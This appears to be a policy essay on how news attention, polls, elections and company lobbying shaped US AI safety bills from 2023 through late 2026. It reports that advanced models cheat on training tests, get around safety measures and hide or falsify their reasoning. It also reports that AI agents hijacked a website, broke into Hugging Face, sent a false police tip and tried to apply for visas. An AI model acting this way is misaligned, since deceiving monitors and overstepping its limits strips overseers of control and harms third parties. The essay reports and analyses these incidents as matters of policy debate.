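Some of the fear concerns models that already exist. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. Part of the problem is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models are also better at cheating on the tests, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Researchers used to catch the cheating by reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a cover story. Some insiders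 think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models.

Fast AI progress gives television little to film. A model that trains its successor would do so on servers in a guarded building, and the risk is to everyone rather than to a particular group. The incidents of 2026 mainly alarmed people who understood them. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and used it as a message board. Anthropic's agents sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia and tried to apply for visas. The most famous achievement of an unreleased model was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. In Magontier's study, newspaper coverage led American communities to build storm shelters only where a storm had already hit, and most warnings about AI concern disasters that have not happened.

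### From the pause letter to the first state laws

The first big wave of attention came in 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter. Its signers asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the companies refused. The letter made news around the world, but no leading company paused and no government imposed a pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement included no specific measures, so governments could agree with it without committing to any action.

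| Date | Decision | What already existed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 June 2023 | British prime minister Rishi Sunak announces a summit on AI safety for the autumn | A government taskforce on advanced models |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report their safety tests | Voluntary commitments that companies made in July |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047 | A finished bill that both chambers had passed |
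| 20 January 2025 | President Trump repeals Biden's order | A campaign promise |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | SB 1047, and a report by experts Newsom had appointed |
| December 2025 | New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act | A bill that the legislature had passed in June, and SB 53 |

Sunak announced his summit eight days after the extinction statement. The timing is consistent with an agenda-setting effect, but also with direct persuasion by the industry. He had met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, before they published the statement, and the insiders were talking to him and to the newspapers in the same fortnight. Journalists were already used to following the industry. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate?*, found that nearly 60 percent of British news articles about AI in 2018 concerned companies' products, announcements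 or other initiatives. This resembles indexing, with companies largely taking the role that officials have in Bennett's account.

Fictional pictures may have helped persuade Biden. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found plenty more to worry about. The order built on months of work with the companies. Biden could issue it without a vote in Congress, and Trump could repeal it the same way on his first day in office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how far the politics had moved since 2023, when OpenAI openly called for licences for the most powerful models. The federal government later opposed state rules for fear of overregulation, and international meetings turned from safety to investment.

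SB 1047 is the best test from these years because it offered a finished remedy and received plenty of coverage. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue them if they failed. Prominent scientists supported it. Most of the large technology companies opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. The veto was easier because his own party was divided and there were no victims' families to whom he had to explain it.

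The laws that passed were milder. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that state legislators turned from liability towards transparency, partly because of the dispute over SB 1047. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require major developers to publish how they assess and reduce the most serious risks. Neither law followed a disaster. Meanwhile, the industry had sought help from the federal government. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes a Senate committee's attempt in June 2025 to make certain broadband money conditional on states giving up AI regulation for ten years. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. Public attention may have kept state legislators interested in the subject, but the content of the laws is easier to explain by their bargaining with companies and governors.

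### A year of warnings from inside the companies

In 2026 the warnings became more urgent, and more of them came from people working on the models.

| 2026 | Warnings and incidents | Decisions and bills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 January | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes a 20,000-word essay on AI's risks | |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities | |
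| Early June | | A 269-page draft of a federal AI law appears |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 23 July | | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | |
| 9–12 September | A researcher's resignation from Anthropic goes viral; Amodei calls for a slowdown | A bipartisan Senate bill is close to introduction |
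| 25–28 September | | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models and withholds GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | | Trump and company heads sign a voluntary safety accord |
| 3 November | | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 24–30 November | Axios reports the fears of staff; Amodei publishes a second essay | |
| By 4 December | | Three federal proposals are on the table |

Amodei's January essay had no obvious effect in Washington. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought its remedies more worth reading than its warnings. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a remarkable shift to April, when Mythos was announced. The shift was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security. They did not need a picture of a victim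 to understand a model that could break into computers, and Anthropic's demonstration of it seems to have moved them more than Amodei's essay did.

The employees' letter came three months later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown. Bloomberg, NBC, Reuters and Politico covered the letter, as The AI Daily Brief noted.

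But a bill offering a remedy was already in Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it five days before the letter, with three sponsors from each party. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill's core came from the June draft. Neither the letter nor the Hugging Face disclosure can therefore have produced the bill, though the disclosure may have affected the day Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it. The letter and the disclosure could still have sped the bill up, but they did not. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found the Senate still on its summer recess in early September, after a week of new revelations about AI safety.

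The September wave was larger. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day. Legislators had again started earlier. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within days. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give companies a duty of care and override state laws.

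The government was divided, which in Robinson's model should have made it easier to influence. Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Vice President JD Vance took a softer line, and Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, said that AI development must slow down. Yet Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to rush through two safety bills. In October the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill but still looked a long way from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

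Trump did change course in one respect. Two weeks after his post about a conspiracy, he and the heads of six companies signed an accord that committed the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. Attention very probably helped put the accord on his agenda, since he had been calling the warnings a hoax. But the accord was voluntary, and it let him avoid a law he did not want. Gowing described officials responding to coverage of the Bosnian war with similar measures.

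It was more than a gesture, though. In early October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. In December the force gave developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) records that twenty other governments and the European Union also acted in September, adopting a joint call, though not a treaty, for control of the most advanced models.

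The companies moved faster than any legislature. OpenAI paused training on 25 September and three days later said it would not release its newest model. It had paused once before, after the Hugging Face breach, which Altman called the first he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His account therefore attributes the first pause to what OpenAI's agents had done. In the case of the second pause, the incidents and the bad publicity came at the same time. A different kind of news coverage had a more traceable effect in October, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would have overridden some state laws, including SB 53. It would have allowed a court to block a model only if a predictable and imminent disaster threatened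 to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or to cause $1 billion of damage. Safety advocates attacked the draft, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs soon said the company would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

### What voters fear and what they vote on

Many Americans were worried about AI in September 2026, but most were not yet voting on it, according to polls collected in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In one poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In another, 60 percent wanted to slow development to make it safe even if China got ahead, and the same share believed AI executives were telling the truth about the dangers. Yet AI ranked only 22nd among voters' most important issues.

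Polls just before the election gave similar results. When the *New York Times* and Siena asked voters to name the issue that mattered most to their vote, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centres, and 22 percent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent picked AI as the country's most important problem. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) conclude that AI was not a top issue for many voters but contributed to worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills.

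An exit poll seems to contradict this. In the NBC poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Hendrix (2026), *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. The results differ largely because the questions did. The *Times* asked people to name a single issue without suggesting any, whereas NBC named AI and asked how much it counted, and a voter can call many issues a major factor. NBC also grouped AI with data centres, which people may dislike for reasons unrelated to what a model might do.

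*A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) calls data centres the industry's Achilles heel because they give people a visible place to direct their efforts against powerful companies. In a CBS exit poll, large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Voters passed more than 30 state and local measures to restrict them, and the new governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on a moratorium. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If it is right, local opposition to data centres could slow AI development more than any law about losing control of AI has so far. But companies can build elsewhere, and a ban on new data centres would not make the models running in existing ones safer.

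Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the result made strong federal legislation much more likely. He expects a bill with tough safety standards to pass in early 2027. That is optimistic, because the bill would need Trump's signature or far more Republican votes than anyone expects, and Democrats disagree among themselves. Some incoming committee leaders have already lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

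The election did show that attention can matter even when most people don't care very much. Leading the Future, a campaign group set up to discourage regulation, started with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that it had raised nothing in the third quarter. In November it lost the one competitive race it had entered, while groups that favour safety rules did well. Politicians who had feared the industry's money now have less reason to fear it.

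### Three federal proposals

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
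| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Binding safety standards, and liability for unintended acts that harm others | Approval before an advanced model's release | No binding federal safety standards |
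| Self-improvement | Regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight | No direct limit | Counts as a category of catastrophic risk |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing what the experts fear. Its regulator could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the act in March 2027 and Trump signed it at once, those measures would start in September 2028, more than a year after the earliest date on which some people expect recursive self-improvement.

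Two of these bills appeared within ten days of Mills's report on staff fears, which is too short a time to write a comprehensive law, and Trahan had been working on hers since the summer. The changes between drafts are better evidence of whether the autumn's attention influenced the bills. The June text would have overridden state AI laws, and Bullock thought this made it harmful on balance. None of the December bills overrides stronger state laws. Hashim calls that a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, and months of alarming news may well have contributed. But Trahan published her revision after the election, when her party no longer needed as many Republican votes, and the larger majority alone could explain the change.

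Amodei's position also moved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes a law built on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace overall. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and giving the government power to block training. These proposals are much stronger than the draft that leaked in October. He still rejects stopping altogether, because he thinks it is infeasible and does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. VandeHei and Allen write that the eleven weeks between his first essay and their column brought no new law and no real enforcement.

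### Whether public pressure is the answer

Campaigners who want more public pressure do not need to persuade a majority to put AI first. Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network of campaign groups, argues that candidates win by combining small groups of voters who each care intensely about an issue. As Hashim and colleagues note, guns and abortion are not top concerns for most Americans, but people who base their vote on them can still decide an election. One advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence outright, and Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports that lawmakers also responded to Amodei's first essay by demanding liability laws.

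Outside pressure would also make governments less dependent on the companies' account of the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. By late October, according to Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, lawmakers and the White House were losing patience with AI leaders as messengers. The campaigners' plan has a weakness, because they can't choose what the public gets angry about. In 2026 people were mostly angry about data centres, bills and jobs, and a legislator can satisfy voters on all of these without addressing recursive self-improvement.

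David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the companies' proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but start-ups can't. He argues that large companies can spread the fixed costs of compliance over a single family of models, while the makers of many small custom models cannot. In September he told Amodei and Altman that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down without asking anyone's permission.

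His first argument is a good reason to write the thresholds carefully, and legislators have tried to. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Anthropic's leaked draft partly supports his suspicion of the company's motives. But the draft proposed light rules and would have removed stricter state ones, so it would have helped Anthropic mostly by sparing it regulation rather than by burdening small rivals. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also thought business interests had won, and he wanted a tougher law.

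Sacks's second argument, that companies don't need permission to slow down, is stronger. A company that believes its own warnings can act on them today, and OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model show that this is possible. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Companies may need permission to slow down together, because doing so may break the law. A week after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that a coordinated slowdown violated antitrust rules.

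In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put institutional reform first. They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects are felt. They take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They consider society's resilience, its ability to withstand harm from any source, the most neglected defence.

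The record of 2026 supports them in one respect. AI had plenty of attention in September. Bills existed, voters were worried and the heads of the leading companies wanted rules, yet Congress passed nothing. Amodei had made a similar complaint in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. A Congress with more technical staff and fewer rival committees might have used the autumn better, and those reforms would be worth having even if the worst fears prove wrong.

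Their disagreement with the campaigners is mostly about time. If the pace depends on organisations, governments have years to rebuild a regulator and strengthen defences, and a law that starts in 2028 is soon enough. If AI can train its own successors by the summer of 2027, institutional reform and most of the SAFE AI Act will come too late. Governments would then have to rely on emergency orders, whatever the Super Intelligence Force can enforce, and the companies' willingness to stop.
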